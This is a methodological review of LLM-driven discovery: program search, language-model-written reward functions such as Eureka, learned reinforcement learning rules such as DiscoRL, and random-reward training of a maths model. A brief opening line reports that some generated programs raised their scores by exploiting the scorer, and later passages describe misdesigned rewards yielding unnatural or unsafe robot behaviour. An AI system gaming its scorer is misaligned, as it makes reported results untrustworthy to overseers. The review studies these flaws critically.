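*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared independent sampling with 12 simple sequential methods on five tasks, giving each method the same number of tokens. Independent sampling did well on circle packing but was usually worse than the sequential methods at finding a short route through 100 cities. On every task, some sequential methods beat it, but which ones depended on the task and the language model. The best of 12 methods will often win partly by luck, and a user would not know in advance which to pick. ShinkaEvolve and two other elaborate systems did not consistently beat the simple sequential methods. Some programs raised their scores by exploiting the scorer instead of solving the task.

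Sequential searches tended to produce increasingly similar programs and seldom recovered from a poor start. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports an extreme case. In a single ShinkaEvolve run on one mathematical constant, none of the 103 programs improved on the starting value, and the search mostly made cosmetic edits to the starting program. Sakarvadia and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to spend part of the budget on independent sampling and start the sequential search from the best results. This improved the final scores of the three elaborate systems by 2% to 21% without increasing the total budget, so sampling and evolution can work better together than either does alone.

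### Verified discoveries

The discoveries themselves stand despite these comparisons. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, and anyone can check the arrangement. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. The scores are exact, so neither result can be a product of best-of-N inflation. But as Gideoni and colleagues point out, a discovery does not by itself show that the search method was good.

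Some practical discoveries also have strong support, although their scores are not exact. AlphaEvolve produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it in every data centre and measured the effect. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

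Verification also covers only the statement someone wrote down. Tsoukalas and colleagues had to check that each Lean statement matched the original problem. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent's proofs revealed that the original wording was ambiguous about the kind of density, and the agent then had to solve the corrected versions. It also solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions. The proof was valid, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued functions.

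## Reward functions written by language models: Eureka and its successors

A reward function is a short program, so a language model can write one and a search can improve it, much as it improves a circle packing or a scheduling rule. However, scoring each candidate requires training an agent with it. Eureka, a system from NVIDIA and several universities, made this kind of search popular in 2023. Most earlier reward searches only adjusted numbers in human-written templates.

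### One round of Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that lists what the robot can observe, such as joint angles and fingertip positions. It does not see the existing human-written reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions.
3. The system trains one policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with each reward that runs without errors.
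4. A task score, which people defined beforehand, rates every policy. The reward behind the best policy wins the round.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning reward with statistics from its training, and writes 16 revised versions.

The task score is Eureka's outer metric. For opening a cabinet, it is 1 if the door is open far enough and 0 otherwise. For a running robot, it is the distance gained at each step. The training statistics list the task score and the value of each reward term at regular intervals during training. By the prompt's guidelines, if a penalty for fast spinning hardly changes, for example, the agent cannot optimise it as written, and GPT-4 should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task score, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

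Rewards from the same round of Eureka can produce very different results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round with eight rewards for a robot arm that has to press a button. The best reward led to a success rate of 89% and the worst to 0%.

A full Eureka search tests 80 reward functions in five rounds of 16. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task and reported the best, so they trained up to 400 policies per task, or 11,600 across all 29 tasks. During a search, they trained only one policy with each reward function. To get the reported score, they trained five new policies with the final one.

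### What the 83% and the 52% measure

Nine of the tasks come from the simulator Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole to turning an object in a robot hand. The other 20 need two robot hands working together. According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

The first figure slightly overstates the detailed results. Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. This is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure seems to include ties.

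The second figure depends on a normalised score:

normalised score = (Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task score. Suppose direct training succeeds 10% of the time, the human reward 50% and Eureka's reward 70%. The normalised score is 60/40 = 1.5, an improvement of 50% over the human reward. Some tasks gave extreme values, so Ma and colleagues limited every score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit makes the average more conservative, but the lower limit hides how far Eureka fell below direct training on any task where it did.

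The five new training runs remove most of the best-of-N inflation, provided Ma and colleagues chose among the five searches before seeing these results. A smaller bias remains because each run's score is the highest of ten measurements taken during training, which favours erratic training over steady training. On the two-handed tasks, Eureka's rewards did produce less smooth learning curves than the human rewards.

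### Four hundred policies against one human reward

The researchers who designed the benchmark tasks wrote the human rewards in this comparison, and Ma and colleagues used them unchanged. They also used settings for the learning algorithm, PPO, that earlier researchers had tuned to make the human rewards work well, which favours the human rewards. Eureka had the advantage of 400 attempts at each task, whereas the human rewards were not revised for the comparison.

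The human rewards must also have taken some attempts, but nobody has counted them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed other researchers about how they had designed the rewards in their driving papers. All eight teams that described their process had started with a weighted sum and changed the weights or terms by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Of the ten papers in the main analysis, only one fully specified its reward and the related details of the learning problem.

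In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined how this manual search affects the rewards. In computational experiments, they found that a reward can overfit to the learning algorithm and its settings, so the best reward for one algorithm may not be the best for another. They also found overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards under realistic conditions.

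The experts also tended to judge each action in each situation separately, although an agent maximises its total reward over a whole episode. For example, a designer might give 0.5 points for every step spent near a goal and 10 points for reaching it, which ends the episode. Each number looks sensible by itself, but an agent that hovers near the goal for 100 steps collects 50 points and has no reason to finish.

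The human baseline has the same fault as a searched reward, because someone selected it for its results with one algorithm. If it loses when a study tests it with a different algorithm, the loss is weak evidence about human skill. Eureka's main comparison avoids this problem because its settings suited the human rewards. But that comparison used only one algorithm, so it cannot show that Eureka's rewards would still be better with another.

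A fairer comparison would also use search to improve the human reward, for instance by keeping its terms and trying 400 sets of weights. Ma and colleagues came close to this in one experiment, where they replaced Eureka's first round with the human reward and let GPT-4 improve it from there. On every task they tried, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka. A search could evidently improve the human rewards, so some of Eureka's lead probably comes from comparing a reward found by search with one that wasn't. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but less good at combining them. If so, Eureka is most useful as an assistant to a human designer.

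GPT-4 probably did not just reproduce the human rewards from its training data. Both benchmarks were released around or after its training cutoff, and most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones.

### Evolution tested at two fifths of the budget

To test whether the rounds of revision mattered, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 first-round rewards and kept the best. This is independent sampling, the baseline that did well in program search. Eureka did better on both groups of tasks after two rounds, which also produce 32 rewards.

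The budgets were equal, so this is fair evidence that a second round helps more than 16 extra first attempts. But Ma and colleagues conclude that evolution is indispensable for Eureka's final performance, which took five rounds and 80 rewards. That claim needs a comparison with 80 independent attempts, which they didn't run, though more attempts might not have closed the gap. The test also can't separate the benefit of building on the best reward from the benefit of seeing its training statistics.

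A second comparison at equal budget supports letting the model write free-form code. In L2R, an earlier system, a language model fills in a template of ready-made reward terms. Ma and colleagues built many of these terms from the human rewards, which gave L2R an advantage. Eureka still outperformed L2R after its first round, when each system had written 16 rewards.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods, including Eureka, with equal amounts of training, and reports diminishing returns from additional rounds of reward design. A likely reason is that most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

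### Four successors and their controls

Later systems changed how the search proposes or judges rewards. LEARN-Opt, from *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025), has a language model invent its own measures of success. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the task score with the preferences of a model that compares recordings of races in the game. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reward terms that the search can reuse and recombine. ARBO, from *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li and colleagues), gives a language-model agent the full record of the search, including failures, and lets it choose what to read and what to try next.

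| System | Policies trained per search | Searches per task | Seeds for the final test | Independent sampling as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 80 | 5, best reported | 5 | 32 rewards, against two rounds |
| LEARN-Opt | 40 | 10, best and average reported | 4 new, plus the search seed | None |
| Gran Turismo | 20 short runs | 10, all counted | 3 | None |
| MLREF | 27 | 3, best reported | 5 | None |
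| ARBO | 128 (72 for walking robots) | 1 reported | None for the main scores | None |

None of the four successors compares its search with asking the language model for the same number of independent rewards. The closest test is a version of ARBO that starts afresh in every round, but its agent can still read about all the earlier attempts. In this respect, the successors have weaker evidence for their search claims than Eureka had in 2023.

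### Most searches ended below the human reward

Cardenoso and Caarls ran both LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. Each search produced one final reward, which they tested on four new seeds. Their averages are unusually informative because most studies report only the best result.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best |
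|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, error × 1,000 (lower) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged "ant", speed (higher) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed (higher) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of time open (higher) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

For both systems, the average final reward was worse than the original on all five tasks. Each final reward was selected from 40 candidates, so the average candidate was presumably worse still. Someone who runs such a search once should expect a worse reward than the one that came with the simulator. The small model explains only part of this, because LEARN-Opt's average was also below the original reward with almost all the other models that Cardenoso and Caarls tried.

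The best of the ten rewards often beat the original, but Cardenoso and Caarls chose it by the same four-seed score that they report, so some of its lead could be luck. For the ant, the score had a standard deviation of 0.42 between seeds, which gives a standard error of 0.21 for four seeds. If all ten rewards were equally good and equally noisy, the best would look about 1.54 × 0.21 = 0.32 too high. The actual lead over the original is 1.03, so most of it is probably real. For the cabinet, the same calculation gives 1.54 × 0.175 = 0.27, which is more than the whole lead of 0.16.

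The searches also overfitted to their one training seed. Policies trained on LEARN-Opt's final rewards kept the cabinet open 36% of the time on average with the seed used in the search, but only 15% with new seeds. Cardenoso and Caarls note that this is harmless if one only wants a trained policy, since the good policy already exists. It matters, however, when claiming to have found a better reward.

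The comparison between LEARN-Opt and Eureka is less reliable. The LEARN-Opt paper attributes Eureka's failure on the cabinet task to source code that described the task poorly, but LEARN-Opt received written descriptions that the researchers had prepared from documentation and code. The few paragraphs of prior knowledge in those descriptions may have decided the result, as with the hints for circle packing.

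### A human reward that experts had refined

The Gran Turismo experiments had a much stronger human baseline. GT Sophy is a racing agent that beats top human players, and experts in game design and reinforcement learning had refined its reward over time. In each round of the new search, a language model writes ten rewards and the system trains agents with five of them. A vision-language model, which can interpret video frames as well as text, compares the agents in pairs. One of the researchers then comments on the winner in plain language. After four rounds, the system does three full training runs with the final reward and GT Sophy's own settings.

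Ma and colleagues ran ten searches with each of three versions. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time off the track or colliding with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Agents trained per search | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 20 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Without human comments | 20 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments (Text2Reward) | 4 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

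The human comments helped. The first two versions trained the same number of agents, and if the comments had made no difference, a gap as large as 10 to 3 would occur about three times in a thousand.

The evidence for the wider search is weaker. Text2Reward produced both invalid agents, but if it and the full system were equally reliable, that would still happen by chance almost one time in four. Text2Reward also trained only a fifth as many agents, so with an equal budget it could have run five searches and kept the best.

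The result itself is still impressive. Three of the ten searches produced agents that finished higher than GT Sophy on average, even though the rule for which agents counted as valid favoured GT Sophy. Experts had worked on GT Sophy's reward, so this success is harder to dismiss than a win over a benchmark's default reward.

### Leads that depend on the average

Liu and colleagues matched their budgets well. MLREF trained 81 policies per task in three searches, while Eureka and a tree-search method called RF-Agent trained 80 each. They then used each final reward to train policies with five new seeds and for much longer. MLREF's average beat that of the better of the other two methods by 25.2% on seven tasks that they group as locomotion, and by 6.6% on ten two-handed tasks.

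MLREF had the best result on six of the 17 tasks, and Eureka beat it on ten. MLREF's average is still higher because it won by large margins on a few tasks, such as lifting a pot, where it succeeded 93% of the time and Eureka 57%. That margin is uncertain, because Eureka's success rate on the pot had a standard deviation of 46.5 percentage points between training seeds. MLREF could also choose the best of several searches, while Eureka had to use its whole budget on one, although its original design includes restarts.

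Li and colleagues report that ARBO's rewards reached an average success rate of 91.8% on ten two-handed tasks, which is 29.9% higher than the average of five rivals and 15.9% higher than the strongest of them, Eureka, at 79.2%. Each score is the highest that any reward reached during the search, on a single training seed, so best-of-N selection inflates it. Every method had the same 128 attempts, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the scores. Li and colleagues retrained the winning rewards on five other seeds, but they used those runs for learning curves, not the main table.

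ARBO also used about 45 times as much input text per reward as Eureka. Li and colleagues count only the rewards tested, arguing that training uses most of the resources, which seems reasonable when one reward takes between 23 minutes and over two hours to train.

Success rates and rankings for the same method vary widely between studies. On one door-closing task, Eureka succeeded 97% of the time in ARBO's comparison and 27% of the time in MLREF's. ARBO's figure is the best score from a search, while MLREF's is an average over new seeds, and the two studies also used different language models and numbers of attempts. REvolve, which evolves a population of rewards, was the strongest of six methods on three of the four groups of tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, but it ranked fourth among the five methods compared with ARBO in ARBO's study.

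The same paper tests 30 design choices, many taken from published methods. Only four clearly helped: keeping the policy from the point in training where its own reward peaked, summarising the feedback, ranking by task success, and showing the model its last four exchanges. With 95% confidence intervals, if all 30 choices were useless, fewer than one on average would appear to help by chance, so these four results are probably not all due to chance. Most of the other features that distinguish one system from another made no reliable difference.

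### What reward discovery adds to a trusted score

Eureka needs a task score written by people before it can start. That score and the task description are the search's only information about what counts as success. If people already have a score they trust, it is unclear what is left to discover.

The best reply is that a score can be correct and still be almost impossible to learn from. A pair of robot hands moving at random almost never unscrews a bottle cap, so if the only reward is 1 for success, nearly every attempt earns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, such as moving the fingers closer to the cap. Li and colleagues found that policies trained directly on success succeeded on average 1.4% of the time across the ten two-handed tasks, while rewards from even the weakest of the six searches led to 64%. Inflation from picking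 the best of 128 cannot plausibly explain such a gap.

A learnable reward is therefore a contribution even when the goal was already known. It contributes less when the score already gives feedback at every step, as with the distance covered by a running robot. In traffic-signal control, where delays provide such feedback, all the methods compared with ARBO reached nearly the same final performance as ARBO.

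This reply supports a result claim but not an intent claim, because any mistake in the score remains. Ma and colleagues saw this with Eureka's humanoid robot, which was scored on speed. They also trained a version using a person's comments on what was wrong with the robot's gait. When 20 people compared videos of the two robots, a large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it ran more slowly.

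*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports more extreme cases. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid, nine earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but two of the paper's authors, who served as the raters, judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not only the search. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Two raters are a very small panel, but the force measurement does not depend on their opinion.

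Searches without a task score need another way to evaluate rewards. LEARN-Opt uses sets of measures written by a language model, but it still relied partly on human measures. Cardenoso and Caarls used their own measures on three of the five test tasks to check how many model-written sets the system needed. When they let the search use their measures directly, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as with the original reward.

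A vision-language model can also act as the judge by watching videos of the trained robots. ERA-U, a method from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, works this way and did better overall than every earlier method except REvolve, although ERA-U's designers had used benchmark scores to choose its settings. When people judged videos, their ratings of task completion correlated strongly with the benchmark score for simple robot-arm tasks, at 0.78, but only weakly for care tasks such as scratching an itch, at 0.36. The force on a patient's arm is hard for a person to see in a video, and probably for a model too.

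## Learned reinforcement learning rules: DiscoRL

Eureka and its successors search for a reward and keep the learning algorithm fixed. DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, uses the game's existing reward and searches for a training objective, the rule by which an agent's network learns from that reward.

The outer metric is this same reward, summed over many games, so the main claims to check are result claims and search claims. A better rule helps agents collect more of any reward people give them, good or bad, so an intent claim hardly arises.

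### Learned Policy Gradient

Most hand-designed algorithms fix in advance what an agent should predict, usually the value function, an estimate of future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) leaves this open. In its method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent's network outputs action probabilities and a prediction y, a list of 30 numbers with no predefined meaning.

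A second network serves as the update rule. It reads a short stretch of the agent's experience backwards. At each step, its inputs are the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor γ, the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and the agent's predictions for the current and next situations. It outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ, and the agent's weights then move in the direction of the

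gradient of [π̂ × log(probability of the action taken) − α × D(y, ŷ)]

where D measures how far the prediction is from its target and α sets how much that matters. If π̂ is 2 for a step to the left, the agent becomes more likely to go left in that situation, and if it is −2, less likely. The target ŷ has no direct effect on behaviour. It becomes useful only if the update rule learns to use the agent's later predictions when it sets π̂.

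To improve the rule, the outer loop trains agents with it for several updates and measures the reward they then collect. It differentiates through those updates to compute the meta-gradient, which describes how small changes to the rule's weights would change that reward. Second-order DARTS similarly differentiates through a single training step.

Oh and colleagues trained LPG in 15 toy environments, mostly small grid worlds, and also chains of decisions with delayed rewards. It outperformed A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, in most of them over 64 seeds. A variant with an ordinary value function in place of the free predictions did much worse. Some of the 30 numbers came to resemble a value function anyway, with high values that started near rewards and spread to neighbouring squares.

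The rule never receives the agent's observations or its list of possible actions, so it can train agents in quite different environments. LPG was trained only on toy problems, but it reached what Oh and colleagues call non-trivial performance on Atari video games. Someone still had to choose the learning rate and α by hand for each new environment.

### From toy environments to 103 games

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025, *Nature*) applies the same principle on a far larger scale. A meta-network with random initial weights produces targets for the agents' policies and for predictions with no preset meaning. Hundreds of agents learn from these targets in parallel, each in its own environment, and the meta-gradient improves the meta-network. After this training, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and new agents learn from its targets. The discovered predictions anticipated large rewards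 and the entropy of the agent's future policy.

People still designed much of the search space. According to *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), an agent under the released rule outputs a policy, 600 free predictions and ordinary value estimates. Retrace, a hand-designed method, supplies the targets for the value estimates. DiscoRL did not have to rediscover the value function as LPG did.

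There are two discovered rules, Disco57 and Disco103, named after the number of environments behind them.

| Rule | Used for discovery | Unseen during discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The same Atari games, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen generates its game levels at random, and DMLab-30 is a set of 3D tasks. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the state of the art on several benchmarks, including in environments not used during discovery. They also report that using more, and more varied, environments for discovery produced stronger rules.

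Disco57's transfer to ProcGen and DMLab-30 is much better evidence for a general rule than the Atari result. Every Atari test agent starts from scratch, but the search had kept changes to the rule that raised scores on these same games, much as NAS designers had tuned their methods on CIFAR-10. Hand-designed algorithms share this problem to some extent, since researchers have refined several of them on Atari. ProcGen and DMLab-30 are not unseen benchmarks for Disco103, because its search included them.

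Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, or about 14 years on a single core, so few groups could repeat it even once. Comparing the two published rules can't replace a repetition, because they were discovered on different games and any difference between them could come from the games, from chance, or from both. Measuring how reliably the procedure produces a rule this good would require several discovery runs on the same games with new seeds.

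### Testing the released rule

Oh and colleagues released their code and the weights of Disco103 under an open licence. They also made every part of the system deterministic, which allows exact reproducibility in Li and Talwalkar's sense. Broad reproducibility would still require running the discovery process repeatedly. But anyone with a single graphics processor can use the weights to train new agents, and so test the result claim without repeating the search. This is a valuable partial substitute, because the search takes so much compute. Training new agents this way cannot test the search claim, however, and outsiders can't use ProcGen or DMLab-30 as unseen tests without the weights of Disco57.

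*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used Disco103 as a reference for a much smaller experiment. It follows DiscoRL's discovery procedure, but its training games are 16 randomly generated neural networks that react to an agent's actions and give rewards. Discovery took about 616 GPU-hours. Gaspard then trained five new agents per task for 4 million steps with each rule, and with DQN, a widely used neural-network version of Q-learning. The table gives average final scores, where higher is better.

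| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN leads Disco103 on four of the six tasks. With five agents each, its lead is clear on Acrobot and Breakout and probable on LunarLander and Space Invaders. Disco103 probably leads on Qbert, and the two are nearly tied on Seaquest.

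This is weak evidence against the original claim because the conditions were so different. Gaspard's agents had two layers of 64 units and read the 128 bytes of the Atari console's memory. The agents in the published Atari tests had large networks that processed images, and trained for 200 million steps. Disco103's average on Qbert was still only 327 after 500,000 steps, so longer training might have changed other results too. In the final test, DQN agents also took their best action, while Disco103's agents drew theirs at random from the learned probabilities, which can lower scores. The Breakout score supports this reading, because Breakout was one of the games used to discover Disco103, yet the rule did hardly better on it than an untrained one. The table does show that Disco103 can't simply replace a standard algorithm on small problems.

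The columns for GREMLIN and the untrained rule are relevant to the search claim. Nearly every random architecture in the DARTS space was good, but an agent learns almost nothing from a random update rule. On the generated games, agents with the untrained rule scored about the same as agents that acted at random. After discovery, Gaspard's rule did better than the untrained one on all 26 games tested, including ten that were not used to discover it. The search therefore does what sampling from the space could not. It is unclear how reliably it does so, because there was only one discovery run. The resulting rule also produced erratic results. On Space Invaders, three of its agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34.

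### Details that reverse a ranking

Luo's tests of Disco103 are more extensive and include some favourable results. On a large version of Catch, a simple game of catching falling objects, Disco103 came within 10% of its own final score after about 133,000 steps. PPO, DQN and A2C took between 246,000 and 351,000 steps to come within 10% of theirs. Disco103's final score was level with A2C's and higher than those of PPO and DQN.

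In a second comparison, Disco103, PPO and a learned optimiser called OPEN each trained for 464,000 steps on simplified versions of Breakout and Freeway. Luo multiplied the rewards by five factors, from 0.01 to 100, and used eight seeds for every combination. After correction for the number of comparisons, Disco103 was reliably better than PPO in none of the ten cases and reliably worse in two, both on Freeway. Against OPEN, it was reliably better in three cases on Breakout and worse in three on Freeway. The systems also differed in their networks and update schedules, so the differences in performance can't be attributed to the learning rules alone.

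In Luo's test of adaptation, most of Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN came from one untuned baseline setting, the size of DQN's replay buffer, the store of past experience it learns from. Halfway through training on Catch, Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions and measured the average score from then on, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. Disco103 led by 0.52, but DQN's buffer held 100,000 steps, most of them from before the reversal, while Disco103's held 28,672. When Luo gave DQN a buffer of that size, DQN led by 0.09, and when Luo emptied DQN's buffer at the moment of the reversal, DQN led by 0.32. In a variant where the reward moved instead, Disco103 kept a small lead with equal buffers and lost it only when Luo emptied DQN's buffer.

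Released weights do not guarantee a faithful test, either. Retrace multiplies its corrections by a series of coefficients, and an earlier version of Luo's code took each coefficient one step too late. Disco103 trailed A2C by 0.39 on the large Catch task with that version, but by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, with the reference version. Luo also tried full Atari Pong, another of the discovery games, and none of 30 runs improved by even two points. A check after a million steps found no activity in the network's first layer, so the set-up probably failed before the rule's quality could matter.

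### One search per method

DiscoRL improves a neural network by meta-gradient, but other methods can also search for a training objective. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They trained neural networks by meta-gradient or evolution, distilled the trained networks into other networks or formulas, and asked a language model, o3-mini, to write new algorithms as code. They applied these methods to LPG, to OPEN and a simpler optimiser, and to the part of PPO that discourages large changes in the policy.

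For the PPO component, the language model's versions did worst on the training environments and best on new ones. The winning programs were close variants of PPO, which already works in many environments and was the search's starting point. Similarly, in one case the best optimiser was nearly identical to Adam, the standard optimiser from which the search started. The search found this program early, and later attempts to use more information made it worse. When a search starts from a good algorithm, the first control should be that algorithm with the same tuning. The researchers also tuned the learning rate of the language model's optimisers separately in every test environment, so those environments were not entirely unseen.

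The language model failed on a version of OPEN with many unusual inputs. Goldie and colleagues could not try it on LPG, because no published algorithm offered a starting point for predictions without a fixed meaning. They conclude that training a neural network is practically the only option for rules with many inputs. They used a 2025 model, however, and stronger ones may do better.

Each search ran only once. The 16 seeds behind every result are repeated runs of training agents with the finished algorithm, so they measure how reliable that algorithm is, not whether a second search with the same method would have found one as good. Goldie and colleagues note that single searches are standard in this field because each one takes so much compute. Single searches were also common in early NAS.

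### Language models that rewrite the algorithm

Two studies from 2026 let language models evolve whole reinforcement learning algorithms. One of them, *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026), builds its search on REvolve, which evolves populations of rewards. The search excludes the usual ingredients, such as value targets built from the agent's own estimates, to force unfamiliar solutions. Every candidate trains on five tasks, with five seeds per task.

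This study controls the comparison fairly well. All algorithms share the same policy network and optimiser, and the baselines are PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC, a strong algorithm for continuous control. Across ten tasks, the better of the two evolved algorithms came first on three, tied for first on two and lost to a standard algorithm on five. On the five tasks not used in the search, it won one, tied one and lost three. On Walker2d, a walking robot task, it scored 1,604 and SAC scored 4,595.

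Two conditions still favoured the evolved algorithms. Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the algorithms' internal settings for each environment after the search, so the comparison is fair only if the baselines were tuned equally. The policy network was fixed, but the algorithms could add other networks. Both learn a model of the environment and plan with it, which takes extra parameters and computation. Every score also comes from the best point during training. Retesting over 100 episodes removes most of the luck from that choice, but the scores don't show that, before training ended, both algorithms often lost what they had learned.

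*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) rewrites up to five components of an existing SAC, PPO or DQN program. It runs a separate search for each task and compares the best program it finds only with the one that search started from. The new program was better in all 26 cases, with median gains of 39.8% for SAC, 83.6% for PPO and 32.1% for DQN.

Those starting programs were the team's own, and some were weak. But the team repeated the search on nine SAC tasks, starting from stronger open-source programs.

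| Task | Own baseline | Evolved from own | Open-source baseline | Evolved from open-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| Walker walk | 680 | 971 | 968 | 973 |
| Walker run | 488 | 586 | 753 | 773 |
| Quadruped walk | 932 | 940 | 925 | 941 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Hopper | 2,475 | 2,781 | 2,361 | 2,833 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
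| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |
| Humanoid | 4,999 | 5,281 | 5,166 | 5,644 |

On these nine tasks, the median gain is 20.1% when evolution starts from the team's own programs and 2.6% when it starts from the open-source ones. On HalfCheetah, evolution improved the team's own program by 78%, but the result was still 18% below the unmodified open-source program. On four of the nine tasks, the program evolved from the weaker starting point did not reach the unmodified open-source baseline.

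Selection inflates the remaining gains. RLDiscover fully trains five finalists with three seeds each and reports the best one's score from those same runs. On Hopper, the spread between seeds implies a standard error of about 600 points for the first evolved program. If all five finalists were equally good and equally noisy, picking the best would overstate its score by about 700 points, more than twice the reported gain of 306. The largest gain in the study, a 363-fold improvement at pushing an object with a robot arm, starts from a score of 5, and the improved score has a standard deviation larger than its average. Rerunning the winners with fresh seeds would have taken little compute compared with the search.

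The programs may be better evidence than the scores. In 16 of 17 SAC tasks, the winning program replaced the usual squared error with a loss less sensitive to large errors. Li and colleagues also tried four winning programs on other tasks, and three improved results on most of them. The agreement between searches suggests that the new loss is useful, but the language model may simply generate it often. Counting how many rejected candidates contained the same change would help separate these explanations. So would comparing the search with independent sampling from the same model, which neither study's ablations include.

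## Random rewards that improved a language model

Eureka, DiscoRL and their successors judge a reward or objective by how well agents perform after training with it. That performance is good evidence for the reward or objective only if agents would have improved less with a reward that contained no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewards on language models and found that one model improved greatly when a virtual coin flip decided every reward. The experiment provides a control for claims of reward discovery, though it did not search for a reward.

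### Five rewards for one model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Shao and colleagues used an update rule called GRPO, which samples 16 answers to each question and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

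If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

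| Reward | What earns 1 point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Matching the known answer | 29.1 | +7.7 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 | +5.7 |
| Wrong answers | Matching the most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | 24.1 | +2.7 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 | 0 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 | −7.6 |

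Only the random reward is a placebo, because it carries no information about the right answers. Rewarding the model for matching wrong answers still gives it some information, because many of them are close to the right ones and the model has to produce a readable answer to match them.

Random rewards give correct and incorrect answers the same average advantage, zero. If most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so the correctness of the rewarded answers does not explain why random rewards work. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random eventually raised accuracy by a similar amount.

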